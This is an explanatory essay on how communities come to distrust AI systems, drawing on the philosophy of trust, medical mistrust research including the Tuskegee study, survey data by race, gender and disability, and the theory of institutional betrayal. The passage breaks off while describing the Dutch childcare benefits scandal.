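# Group distrust of AI systems: how it forms, spreads and lasts, and whether it can be repaired

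## What trust, distrust and medical mistrust are

Group distrust of AI systems is a shared expectation among members of a community that these systems, or the organisations behind them, will fail or harm people like themselves. Some members have been harmed by such a system directly, while others have only heard what happened to a relative or neighbour, or distrust an algorithm because they already distrust the office that uses it. Health researchers have studied a similar distrust in medicine for more than two decades, examining why patients from mistreated groups are suspicious of doctors and hospitals and how that suspicion affects their health.

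### Trust and reliance

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". A person who trusts someone leaves them able to harm what she cares about, and feels confident that they won't. People can do this without deciding to, as when they fall asleep on a train among strangers without thinking about thieves. Baier's *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997) also denied that a truster has to choose the risk or imagine being betrayed.

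Trust also tends to cover something in particular. Baier describes it as A trusting B with C, something A values, and giving B some freedom to judge how best to look after it. B can fail by doing too much as well as too little, as when a well-meaning babysitter in Baier's example repaints the nursery purple. The psychologist Monica Webb Hooper describes a more serious case in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Distrust to Confidence* (2024). In 1989 members of the Havasupai, a tribe of 650 people, asked a professor at Arizona State University to help them understand the rise of diabetes in their community, and they supplied genetic samples. They later learned that researchers had also used the samples to study inbreeding and alcoholism. The tribe had trusted the university with the samples only for the purpose of understanding diabetes.

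Relying on someone takes less than trusting them, because it doesn't require counting on their good will. Baier imagines a shop where somebody has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there, but they now rely on the security guards to frighten off poisoners instead of trusting in anyone's good will. Failing someone who only relies on you is also not a betrayal. If Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours who used his regular habits as a clock might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

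The weak point of this account is its reliance on good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes the objections that people trust strangers without assuming any warmth from them, and distrust careless people who wish them no harm. A looser definition avoids both problems by treating trust as accepting vulnerability to someone or something in the expectation that it will act competently and with regard for one's interests. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make such trust well placed. Whether an organisation has those qualities is a separate matter from whether people trust it.

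### Distrust, mistrust and having no view

Suppose a doctor refers three women to the same hospital for the same operation. Ruth moved to the city last week and has no opinion of the hospital. Ines is uneasy about all hospitals. She can't say what she thinks will go wrong, but she puts off the appointment and asks another doctor whether she needs the surgery. Dora expects this hospital to harm her, because its staff sent her sister home in severe pain and she thinks they will do the same to her.

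Ruth merely lacks trust. Ines feels mistrust, a general unease or suspicion toward a kind of institution. Dora distrusts the hospital, meaning that she expects it to fail or harm her. Webb Hooper makes nearly the same distinction between a vague unease whose source may be unclear and a firm belief that doctors or institutions are untrustworthy. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, calls trust and distrust "contraries but not contradictories". Nobody can both trust and distrust a person about the same thing, but one can do neither, like Ruth. The hospital might win Ruth over with a leaflet about its success rates, but Dora already has information that suggests it will fail or harm her.

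Distrust is also more than a choice not to rely on someone. A person may choose not to rely on a colleague who is busy, and no one takes offence, but people usually mind being distrusted. Distrust normally leads people to withdraw, but not always. If Dora distrusts the only hospital in her town, she may well still go, and have her sister stay by the bed to watch the staff.

She can also distrust the staff without thinking they are malicious. The political philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy, drawing on Martin Luther King Jr.'s writings about white moderates, treats distrust as a confident belief that others will not act justly, whether from fear, ignorance or some other cause. This is narrower than ordinary usage, but it fits much of communities' distrust of institutions, since they often complain of neglect.

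### What people distrust when they distrust AI

A person who says she distrusts "AI" may mean the system, which is the software itself. Or she may mean the developer who builds it, the deployer who uses it on or for people, or the overseer, such as a regulator or auditor, whose job is to check the developer and deployer.

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that estimates a person's risk of a wide range of future illnesses. Independent agencies have certified the program, and a health insurer uses its estimates to raise a customer's premium or refuse her cover. She may still distrust the program because she distrusts the insurer, which has a financial reason to overestimate risks even if it never does so. Another customer might doubt the software because its developer trained it on records of people unlike her, and a third might suspect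 that the certifying agencies depend on the developer's fees. Each doubt has a different target and calls for different evidence. A test of the program's accuracy provides evidence about the software, but hardly any about what the insurer does with the scores.

Paaßen and colleagues cite research suggesting that trust and distrust toward one system can coexist, while philosophers mostly hold that the two exclude each other. Both views can be right under Baier's formula, because a customer can trust the program to add up risk factors correctly and distrust it as a basis for setting her premium.

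Some writers think that trust in AI should always be directed at the organisations behind it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) takes a relational view, in which anyone who uses an AI system enters into indirect relationships with its developers, its deployers and even lawmakers, and talk of trustworthy machines can hide what those people owe the user. Bruce Schneier reaches a similar conclusion from a security perspective in *AI and Trust* (2023). He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on a friend's character and intentions, from social trust, which rests on laws and technologies that make strangers' behaviour predictable. He argues that AI calls for social trust, and that governments should therefore regulate the companies that control it.

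Scholars disagree about whether anyone can trust the software itself. In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), Joshua Hatherley argues that people can only rely on it, as they rely on the sun to rise. He compares a burglar, who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, with a chronically ill patient who expects his family doctor to relieve his pain. Only the patient trusts the other person. The usual explanations of this difference are that trust depends on the other party's motives or on what the other party ought to do. Hatherley argues that an AI system has neither motives nor obligations, so it can't be trusted under either explanation. After a fatal misdiagnosis, he says, people would blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, and blaming the program would be misguided.

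C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that people can trust things that are not agents. A climber, for example, trusts her rope when she stops wondering whether it will hold. Nguyen's 2021 essay in the New Statesman applies this idea to betrayal, arguing that people make a tool part of their own thinking, as they do with their memory, and feel betrayed when it stops working as part of them. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) argues that reserving the concept of trust for agents also limits people's ability to distrust anything else.

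Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, agree with Hatherley about mere tools, because they think trusting or distrusting someone is a way of treating them as a person. They add that AI researchers disagree about whether AI systems are mere tools. The AI company Anthropic discusses its model Claude as if it were a person, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio bases his safety argument for a "Scientist AI" on preventing it from having any agency. They leave open whether an AI system could ever be a person.

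The answer matters little for group distrust. Dora could expect a machine to harm her without having any theory of its motives, so people can distrust software in the sense used above. Hatherley's argument also concerns trust between persons. He explicitly sets aside trust in groups and institutions, which include most developers, deployers and overseers. His remark about blame still applies. People who feel wronged by an AI system, and not just inconvenienced, probably have some person or organisation in mind.

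### Medical mistrust

Medical mistrust is the belief that health care providers or institutions act against the interests of oneself or one's group. Researchers measure it with questionnaires and study its causes and effects, including whether people who report more of it delay cancer screening or stop taking their medication. Webb Hooper observes that scientists usually write "mistrust" when they discuss minority patients, though "distrust" would be more accurate. This literature applies to Dora at least as much as to Ines.

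Shukla, Schilt-Solberg and Gibson-Scipio (2025), in *Medical Mistrust*, set out to clarify the term through a concept analysis, a method that sorts what authors have written about a concept into its attributes, its antecedents and its consequences. They searched for work from 1990 to 2024, found 866 articles and kept 95, all on the United States. From these they drew four attributes:

- suspicion of individual providers' intentions, as when a patient wonders why her doctor really wants her to have a screening test;
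- lack of confidence in institutions, including hospitals, insurers and drug companies;
- fear of exploitation and harm, especially the fear that someone will use patients for profit or experiments without their informed consent;
- doubt about the care itself, that is, whether treatments work and are safe.

The list separates people, organisations and products, much as one has to do with AI. It has no entry for regulators.

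One of their invented cases shows how medical mistrust can apply to one treatment but not another. Robert, a 60-year-old African American man, has taken his diabetes medication as prescribed for over ten years. When his doctor says he needs open-heart surgery, he hesitates, thinking of past abuses of Black patients and of stories he grew up with. He agrees only after nearly dying.

Shukla and colleagues report that researchers describe medical mistrust as "group-based", and that some regard it as a form of self-protection. The group-based finding partly reflects their search, which concentrated on studies of marginalised groups. They also argue that mistrust is a separate construct with its own negative emotions, rather than low trust. The second attribute they list, a lack of confidence, is hard to reconcile with that claim. The distinction still matters in practice, because a survey that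 asks only how much people trust their hospital cannot separate those who mistrust it from those who simply have little trust in it.

### The Tuskegee syphilis study

This literature often cites a study that the U.S. Public Health Service began in 1932 with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama to record the course of untreated syphilis in Black men. *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the main facts. The study initially involved 600 men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without. Researchers did not obtain their informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments including syphilis, anaemia and fatigue. In return for taking part, the men received medical examinations, meals and burial insurance. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis and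 was becoming widely available, but the researchers did not offer it to the men.

The 399 men already had late latent syphilis when they joined the Tuskegee study. The researchers did not infect them, according to the CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*. But because the men went untreated, some women caught the disease from them.

The Tuskegee study continued until 1972, when the Associated Press reported on it. A government advisory panel judged it "ethically unjustified" and in October advised stopping it. Officials announced its end a month later. A lawsuit led to a $10 million settlement in 1974, which gave each surviving man in the syphilitic group $37,500. President Bill Clinton formally apologised in 1997. Researchers still debate how much present-day distrust stems from the study.

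People in Tuskegee had known about the study all along, but they thought it was a special government health programme. This is a very clear case of people trusting something untrustworthy. The free examinations and meals would have given the men little reason to suspect it.

### Why compare medicine with AI

Patients depend on expert judgements they cannot easily check, as do people when an algorithm helps decide their loan, benefit or bail. In both medicine and AI, some groups have had more to fear than others. Paaßen and colleagues mention face recognition systems that perform differently depending on gender and skin colour, and unjustifiably high risk scores for Black people in the US criminal justice system. Medical researchers have also studied the people who matter most here, those who distrust an institution because of what it did to somebody else. The two fields also increasingly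 overlap because hospitals use AI.

One limit of the comparison is that AI systems are many and change quickly. A single agency ran the Tuskegee study for forty years, whereas a developer can replace a model within months, and the same language model may be used in both a homework helper and a benefits office. Someone harmed by a system last year cannot easily tell what that implies about the system she is dealing with now, although the same company may well have made both.

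People also often don't know that someone has used an AI system on them. A patient knows she has seen a doctor, even if the doctor lies about the purpose, as in Tuskegee, but a rejected loan applicant may never learn that a program scored her. This is one reason Schneier wants laws that make companies disclose when they use AI. Secrecy can keep distrust from forming, but it may also widen distrust later, when people find out and cannot tell which past decisions involved a machine.

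Finally, people usually have no personal relationship with an AI system like the one they have with a doctor. The patient in Hatherley's example has had the same physician for 15 years, and someone who is suspicious of hospitals may still trust a doctor she knows. Most people scored by an algorithm have no such person to turn to. Chatbots differ because they converse, and Schneier expects people to mistake them for friends when they are services. He also expects the companies that run them to profit from the mistake.

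## What makes distrust collective, and which groups distrust AI

Group distrust can mean that many members of a group happen to distrust the same thing, that they distrust it because of how their group fares, or that they expect one another to distrust it. These do not always occur together. Suppose a city housing office uses a program to decide whose repairs come first.

Forty tenants on the Northfield estate distrust the program because it has lost a repair request from each of them. They have never discussed it with each other. A pollster would find widespread distrust there, but it consists of forty separate grievances.

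Halima lives on another estate and has never asked for a repair. She distrusts the program because her Somali neighbours wait longer than other tenants, and she expects to wait longer too. If the program handled her first request quickly, she might think she had been lucky, because her expectation was never based on her own experience.

On Halima's estate, people also disapprove of anyone who uses the program. Her neighbour Yusuf secretly reports his repairs through it at night and thinks it works well. When a new family moves in, he warns them against it anyway, because everyone else does and he doesn't want to seem to be on the office's side. A confidential survey would count Yusuf among those who trust the program, but the new family would assume he distrusts it.

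Yusuf's warning could also be sincere. Perhaps he writes fluent English and thinks the program misreads requests from people who don't. He would then trust it with his own repairs but not with theirs, so his distrust would be about the group rather than himself.

Here, group-level distrust means distrust like Halima's. Members share it, it concerns how an institution or system treats the group, and it doesn't depend on each member's own experience. It often occurs together with the other kinds. The Northfield tenants, for example, might compare experiences, notice that the program loses mostly requests from one part of the estate, and start warning newcomers. The distinction still matters, because fixing the bug would probably satisfy the Northfield tenants, while Halima would want to see how long Somali families wait. The warnings on her estate could also continue after most people there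 had privately changed their minds.

### The Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale

Health researchers often measure distrust like Halima's with the Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale. The scale's developers wanted to study how medical mistrust relates to breast cancer screening and treatment among Black and Latina women, according to *Measuring research mistrust in adolescents and adults* (Knopf, Krombach and colleagues, 2021). Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and ten of them contain the words "my ethnic group".

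The statements cover three themes. The first is suspicion of doctors and other health workers. One statement, for example, is that members of the respondent's ethnic group should be wary of what doctors tell them. The second is disparities in care, which includes a statement that the group gets the same care as everyone else, scored in reverse. The third is lack of support, which includes whether doctors have the group's best interests in mind. Respondents also judge whether doctors hide information from the group, use its members as guinea pigs or dismiss their complaints. Only the twelfth statement is about the respondent's own treatment.

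*Pilot evaluation of the Health Organization and System Trustworthiness scale* lists the seven statements in the short form of the Medical Mistrust Index, which Shukla and colleagues trace to work by LaVeist and colleagues in 2000. They include the claims that health care organisations usually cover up their mistakes and care more about money than about people. People from any group could agree with these. Somebody who thinks hospitals overcharge everybody would score high on the index, but could score low on the group-based scale because of its wording.

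Answers to the group-based scale also show that some people hold this view without having been mistreated themselves. In *Black parents' views and understanding of prenatal genetic testing*, a British survey, 84 of 110 parents agreed that health professionals don't take their ethnic group's complaints seriously. Only 49 said that staff had personally treated them unfairly because of their ethnicity, so at least 35 parents believed their group's complaints weren't taken seriously without reporting unfair treatment of their own. They could have learned this from relatives, the news or watching how staff treated others.

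Al-Hasan, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and ethnic differences in social determinants of health*, found a similar gap among patients newly diagnosed with liver cancer in Texas and Florida. Of the Black patients, 22.6% agreed that doctors hide information from people of their group, while 12.2% said they had been treated unfairly themselves. High mistrust, defined as an average answer above 3, was present in 14.2% of Black patients, 3.3% of Hispanic patients and 0.7% of white patients. After adjustment for age, gender, education and employment, the odds of high mistrust were about 19 times higher for Black than for white patients. That estimate is very rough (confidence interval about 4 to 88) because only around two white patients had high mistrust. All 833 people surveyed were already patients of one of four health systems and had agreed to take part, so the survey would miss people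 who mistrust hospitals enough to stay away.

The scale measures shared norms less well. Three statements are about what group members "should" do, for example that they should not confide in doctors because it will be used against them. A respondent may agree because she thinks this is sensible advice, or because her family would be angry if she talked to a doctor about private matters. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask how other members would react to someone who confided. They would also have to ask what each member privately thinks, or they would misread people like Yusuf.

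Researchers also disagree about whether the scale measures one thing or several. *Understanding Black Women's Lived Experiences of Medical Mistrust and Trust* found that the original three themes fitted the answers well. *The potential mediating role of depression on medical mistrust* instead found two factors (clusters of statements that people tend to answer alike) among Black adults, one with eight statements expressing mistrust and the other with four expressing trust. In the British survey, the statements about lack of support had an internal consistency of only 0.49, compared with 0.83 for the whole scale. This measure approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement also agree with the others.

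The wording may explain some of this. The scale has four favourable statements, the same number as the trust factor, and people may answer favourable and unfavourable statements differently. Knopf and colleagues had this problem when they adapted six of the statements to medical research. The one favourable statement, that researchers treat the respondent's group the same as others, didn't fit with the other five. Dropping it raised the internal consistency among adults from 0.853 to 0.912. Knopf and colleagues suspected that people had trouble with the reversed statement.

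The scale is also limited by its focus on ethnicity. Knopf and colleagues added "racial" to the wording, but the scale would need statements about disabled or transgender people to measure whether they expect bad treatment as members of those groups. *Medical Mistrust, COVID-19 Stress, and Intent to Vaccinate in Racial–Ethnic Minorities* notes that researchers have rarely studied the scale in Asian groups, although it was reliable in that study's overall sample.

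### Questionnaires about trust in AI

Researchers who study trust in AI mostly use a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. It has twelve statements, seven about trust and five about distrust, which respondents rate from 1 to 7. Researchers usually replace "the system" with "the AI", so a typical statement is "I am confident in the AI". Each statement concerns one respondent and one system, and none mentions a group.

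*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested this questionnaire on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and filled in the questionnaire after each. The AI worked properly in one video and failed in the other. When the car failed, it seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. When the chatbot failed, it gave absurd answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

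Jian and colleagues had found that trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations around −0.95, and concluded that they were one dimension. The new data didn't fit that model. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust did better, as these measures of fit show:

| Measure of fit | Target | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (lower is better) | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
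| SRMR (lower is better) | .08 or less | .085 | .051 |
| CFI (higher is better) | .95 or more | .887 | .952 |

The two-factor model still missed one of the targets by a wide margin, but Scharowski and colleagues recommend scoring trust and distrust separately, which agrees with the view that distrust is more than a lack of trust. They also cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on how people interact with AI measure distrust.

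Wording could again partly explain the two factors, because all five distrust statements are negative and all seven trust statements are positive. Distrust was associated with negative feelings but only weakly with positive ones, which is some evidence of a real difference between trust and distrust. But the feelings questionnaire also used positive and negative words, so this doesn't fully answer the objection.

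Neither score would measure Halima's distrust, because she could watch the chatbot answer every question correctly, rate it highly, and still expect the housing office to use such programs in ways that leave Somali families waiting.

It would be easy to adapt the group-based scale for medical research to AI. Knopf and colleagues' statement that medical researchers hide information from the respondent's racial or ethnic group could become "Companies that build AI systems hide information from people of my racial or ethnic group," which would measure distrust of developers. Halima's case would need a statement about deployers, such as "Public offices use AI in ways that put people of my ethnic group at a disadvantage." If an item mentioned only "AI," it would be unclear whom the respondent had in mind.

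Such a scale should probably leave out personal experience or measure it separately. Knopf and colleagues dropped statements that assumed contact with researchers, because most people have never met one. The problem is worse with AI, because people often don't know when a system has evaluated them.

*I had nobody to turn to* (2026) asked 73 people, most of them LGBTQ+, how comfortable they felt mentioning their identity to a chatbot, among other things. This is close to a group-based question because, like the medical statement about confiding in doctors, it connects what people expect from the system with the group they belong to. The sample is much too small to show how common such unease is, but a larger survey could use the question.

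### A public that is wary of AI in general

Pollsters usually ask everyone the same general question about AI and compare the answers by race, gender or age. The answers have become more negative. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Only 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use it responsibly.

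Much of this concern is about jobs and privacy rather than how AI treats any particular group. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next two decades. In another Pew survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), roughly seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure. A white office worker and a Black office worker might give the same answers for the same reasons, and their wariness would not be evidence of group-level distrust.

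Gottfried and colleagues' February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults allows the most detailed comparison between groups. Participants predicted how AI would affect society and themselves over the next 20 years. The table gives percentages, leaving out those who expected equally good and bad effects and those who were unsure about society.

| Group | Society: negative | Society: positive | Oneself: negative | Oneself: positive | Oneself: not sure |
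|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 40 | 16 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| Men | 36 | 22 | 27 | 29 | 16 |
| Women | 43 | 11 | 33 | 17 | 22 |
| White | 43 | 15 | 33 | 21 | 18 |
| Hispanic | 36 | 18 | 26 | 23 | 24 |
| Black | 35 | 15 | 26 | 20 | 27 |
| Asian (English speakers) | 24 | 30 | 20 | 41 | 10 |
| Ages 18–29 | 48 | 14 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Ages 65 and over | 35 | 15 | 28 | 17 | 29 |

Adults under 30 are the most negative age group about AI, though they are also the most likely to use chatbots. Pew Research Center found that 55% of them were more concerned than excited in 2026, up from 31% in 2021. In Gallup's survey, the share of them with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41% in one year.

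YouGov (2026), by contrast, asked Americans how much they trust AI and found that younger adults trusted it more than older ones. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a survey from November 2025, 55% of adults under 30 had at least some trust in the information AI provides, compared with 42% of those aged 30 to 44. The polls' questions differ enough to explain the conflicting results. A student may trust a chatbot to summarise a chapter and still think that companies will use the same technology to avoid hiring her.

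The evidence is mixed on whether young people distrust AI as a group because they expect it to ruin their careers in particular. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Generation Z as the most pessimistic about jobs. In Gallup's survey, however, 75% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce jobs, compared with 84% of those aged 45 to 59.

Comparisons between countries have the same weakness, because a national average doesn't show whether people think AI treats them worse than it treats others. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of hospital patients' attitudes to AI, covered 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Patients were mostly favourable, but they preferred systems that can explain their results and wanted doctors to lead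 the decisions. Attitudes varied with patients' social and demographic characteristics. The hospitals recruited whoever was available, so the results don't represent the countries' populations, and people who avoid hospitals could not take part.

### Gender, gender identity and disability

Women are more negative about AI than men in most of these surveys. In Pew's survey, about twice as many women said AI would affect them badly as said it would affect them well, while men were almost evenly split. NORC found that 46% of women and 54% of men had at least some trust in information from AI.

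Familiarity may account for part of the difference between men and women. In NORC's survey, 80% of people who used AI daily had at least some trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who never used it. Pew found that men were more likely than women to use chatbots every day. But trust may equally lead people to use AI more. These surveys cannot show how many women distrust AI because they think it treats women badly.

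NORC found at least some trust among 35% of adults with incomes under $30,000 and 58% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. The reason for this gap is also uncertain. Poorer people may have had worse experiences with automated decisions about benefits or credit, or they may just use AI less. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) notes that earlier surveys found no consistent relation between income and attitudes to AI.

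There is more reason to suspect group-level distrust among transgender, nonbinary and disabled people. *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025) describes a survey that Haimson and three colleagues presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The survey had 742 participants (University of Michigan, *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The researchers combined a nationally representative sample with extra participants who were trans, nonbinary, disabled or members of racial minorities, because an ordinary poll would include too few of them to compare. Participants answered questions about their general attitudes to AI, including how much good they expected from it at work and elsewhere, and their plans to use it.

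Nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes toward AI. Transgender people were significantly more negative than cisgender people. Disabled participants, particularly those who were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions, were more negative than nondisabled participants.

Haimson links these results to the harm AI systems do to the same groups. For example, face recognition often misclassifies trans and nonbinary people, and diagnostic algorithms can keep disabled people from getting care. He argues that systems that sort everyone into fixed categories tend to fail people who don't fit them, and that "people notice".

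This explanation is plausible, but the questions were about attitudes to AI in general. A nonbinary participant could have answered negatively because of face recognition, fears for their income as an illustrator, or their friends' dislike of AI. The Advocate's *Can queer people trust AI* reports that the researchers had not planned to ask about AI, but participants in their earlier work kept bringing up their scepticism. This gives the explanation some further support, because it makes it likelier that these communities were already discussing AI, but it doesn't show whether they were discussing harm to their group.

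### Race, where the results run against expectation

Haimson and his colleagues found that Black participants viewed AI more positively than white participants did, despite the documented bias of some AI systems against Black people and the higher medical mistrust among Black patients.

Other polls also show that white Americans are at least as worried about AI as Black Americans are. Pew found that Black adults were less likely than white adults to expect AI to harm society, and that the two groups use chatbots at about the same rate. In a poll of registered voters reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, white voters were more likely than nonwhite voters to think AI use was moving too fast. NORC found no difference by race or ethnicity in trust in information from AI. However, its report compares only Hispanic adults, non-Hispanic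 white adults and everyone else. The last group would combine Black and Asian adults, whose views differ considerably in Pew's data.

Pew's figures suggest that part of the gap comes from people who have no firm view. Black adults were 7 points less likely than white adults to expect AI to affect them badly, but they were no more likely to expect a good effect and 9 points more likely to be unsure. Hispanic adults were also more often unsure than white adults. An office that began using AI on these communities could not assume that people who were unsure trusted it.

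Asian adults are more favourable towards AI. Twice as many expected AI to benefit them as to harm them, and 70% used chatbots, compared with 46% of white adults. The pattern remained when Gottfried and colleagues accounted for gender, age, income and education. Pew surveyed only English-speaking Asian adults, so the figures leave out many recent immigrants.

Haimson warns against concluding that AI works well for Black communities. He suggests that the positive answers may express a practical or hopeful openness to technology despite its harms, and he recommends interviews to check this. His caution seems right, because people answering a general question about AI have to weigh very different uses together. A Black nurse may expect AI to save her hours of paperwork, and also expect the police to use face recognition in ways that get people like her son arrested. If the paperwork matters more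 to her daily life, she will tell a pollster that AI will affect her positively, but she could still choose the most distrustful response to a statement about how the police use AI on people of her race.

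## When harm from an AI system is an institutional betrayal

A group's distrust of an office that uses AI may stem from a wrong the office did to people who needed its help. Psychologists have studied such wrongs in universities, churches and armed forces. In *Institutional Betrayal*, Smith and Freyd use the term for cases where an institution "causes harm to an individual who trusts or depends upon that institution". Most of their examples concern sexual violence and how universities and the US military treated people who reported it, but they expected the concept to apply to many other kinds of harm.

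### What counts as a betrayal

People can suffer institutional betrayal even if they have never trusted the institution, as long as they depend on it. Smith and Freyd mention people from marginalised groups who don't trust the legal system to take their reports of domestic violence seriously, but need it to get a divorce.

The harm can come from an act or an omission, usually a failure to do something the institution had promised to do or that only it could do. When a student reported that a University of Notre Dame football player had assaulted her, campus police took two weeks to interview him, which was an omission. The university later refused to show her parents the records of the case, which was an act.

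Institutions often add to the harm by how they respond, for example by denying it, delaying or blaming the victim. Four of the seven items in Smith and Freyd's original questionnaire concern the response: making the experience hard to report, responding inadequately, covering it up, and punishing the victim. The other three concern what the institution did or failed to do beforehand, such as not taking steps to prevent the experience. A bad response is therefore common in institutional betrayal but isn't required.

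The questionnaire covers what the institution did, but not how betrayed the respondent felt. Smith and Freyd designed it this way because, in their theory, someone who needs an institution may avoid noticing that it has wronged her, since noticing would put the relationship at risk.

Suppose Marta receives a rent allowance from her city, and a program stops it after confusing her with another woman of the same name. If a clerk notices the next morning, restores the payment and explains what happened, it was an error. If the office has known for a year that the program confuses people who share a name, and tells her to prove that she isn't hiding income, it has betrayed her. A fraudster who used AI to imitate her voice and empty her bank account might cost her the same amount, but he wouldn't have betrayed her, because she never depended on him. If the office only replaced a clerk she liked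 with a slow chatbot, she would be disappointed but not betrayed.

The line between error and betrayal is the hardest to draw, because someone could nearly always have done more to prevent an error. *Racial Discrimination as a Traumatic Bedrock of Healthcare Avoidance* defines betrayal in health care to cover institutions that "should reasonably be expected to care for and protect" their patients. This suggests asking what the institution could reasonably have done. An office that tests its program properly and still misses a rare fault hasn't betrayed anyone.

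### Smith's study of patients

Smith (2017), in *First, do no harm*, applied the concept to ordinary medical care. She surveyed 707 adults who had used health care in the United States, recruiting them on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 73% were white. Her 2016 dissertation of the same title appears to use the same respondents and gives fuller results.

Participants read a list of bad medical experiences, such as a wrong diagnosis or a procedure that hurt more than expected. About 80% had had at least one. These participants then marked, on a second list, any ways a health care institution had played a part, such as covering up a mistake or making it hard to complain. Two-thirds of all participants marked at least one item. The most common was a failure to take steps to prevent the unpleasant experience (31.5%), followed by inadequate responses to complaints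 and denial of the patient's experience (24.8% each).

The two-thirds figure is high partly because the threshold is low. A patient could mark the most common item because nobody had explained a drug's side effects to her, which is a much smaller wrong than anything at Notre Dame. But 17.5% of the people who had a bad experience reported no betrayal, so the questions didn't count every bad experience as one. *Who Should Address Healthcare Institutional Betrayal and How?* cites other studies in which at least one such betrayal was common among college students and people with chronic illnesses.

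People who reported more betrayal were also more likely to have disengaged from health care, for example by ignoring a doctor's advice or not seeking care they felt they needed. The correlation was 0.36, so betrayal statistically accounts for about 13% of the variation in disengagement. Those who reported more betrayal also trusted health care organisations less, even after Smith controlled for their trust in physicians and their history of hospital stays.

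In Smith's data, betrayal was associated with lower trust in organisations whether or not patients trusted their own physician. After bad medical experiences, the patients who trusted their physician more showed a larger drop in trust in organisations. Smith wrote in the dissertation's abstract that trust in one's physician had softened the effect of betrayal, but neither the results in the dissertation nor the 2017 article support this. Perhaps a patient who is sure her doctor did his best blames the hospital instead. If the same is true outside medicine, a kind caseworker may do little to protect trust in an office whose program has wrongly cut people's benefits.

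The link between betrayal and lower trust was also stronger among participants who said they had trusted the institution beforehand. This is consistent with betrayal being different from other bad experiences, because people with little trust have less of it to lose.

Smith asked all her questions in one survey, so it cannot show whether the betrayal or the distrust came first. A patient who already distrusted hospitals might remember more of the hospitals' mistakes, or interpret a muddle as a cover-up. The survey also found no reliable difference between racial groups in reported betrayal, though some groups were very small, with only 19 Native American participants. Still, institutional betrayal can happen to anyone. It becomes a group matter when people think the institution treats their group this way.

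Smith also discusses how to respond well to an error. In her example from the nursing literature, a patient notices that his intravenous drip is running too fast. The nurse apologises, admits that the dose was risky and thanks him for calling. Although the error was potentially serious, the patient may well trust the ward more afterwards.

### Who betrays when software does the harm

Joshua Hatherley argues that AI systems have no obligations. If he is right, the program could not have betrayed Marta, even if no clerk ever looked at her case. The betrayer would be the city office that deployed the program, or perhaps a developer who hid its faults when selling it or an overseer who never checked it.

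People may still experience the program itself as the wrongdoer. In *Humble Machines*, Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022) agree that AI systems have no beliefs or feelings, but point out that people tend to imagine they do. They add that people can reasonably attribute such attitudes to a system's owners. C. Thi Nguyen's work on tools also allows for feeling betrayed by an object.

These views are compatible, because one is about who must answer for the harm and the other is about whom or what the victim stops trusting. Smith helps to connect them by arguing that people take a single employee's conduct as a sign of what the institution values, as when an insurance clerk refuses to cover an effective drug because of its price. People can take a program that refuses claims in the same way. If Marta sees the program as carrying out the city's wishes, she will probably distrust the city's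 letters and clerks too. If she sees it as a broken machine, she may only ask to deal with a human next time.

The second reading is convenient for the office, which can replace the software without explaining why it let an unsupervised program stop people's rent payments. But victims may not always prefer this reading.

The institution that people depend on is usually the deployer of an AI system, not its developer. Marta needs the city and has probably never heard of the company that wrote the program. The developer is more likely to be the betrayer when people use its product directly, for example when someone relies on a chatbot for medication advice and the company has hidden evidence that the advice is dangerous.

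### Two benefits scandals

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal meets every condition, including the institution's bad response. Parents relied on the benefit to pay for nurseries, and often had already spent it when the tax authority demanded it back. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning program to estimate which applications were likely to be wrong or fraudulent. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the program did not show them the reasons for the score.

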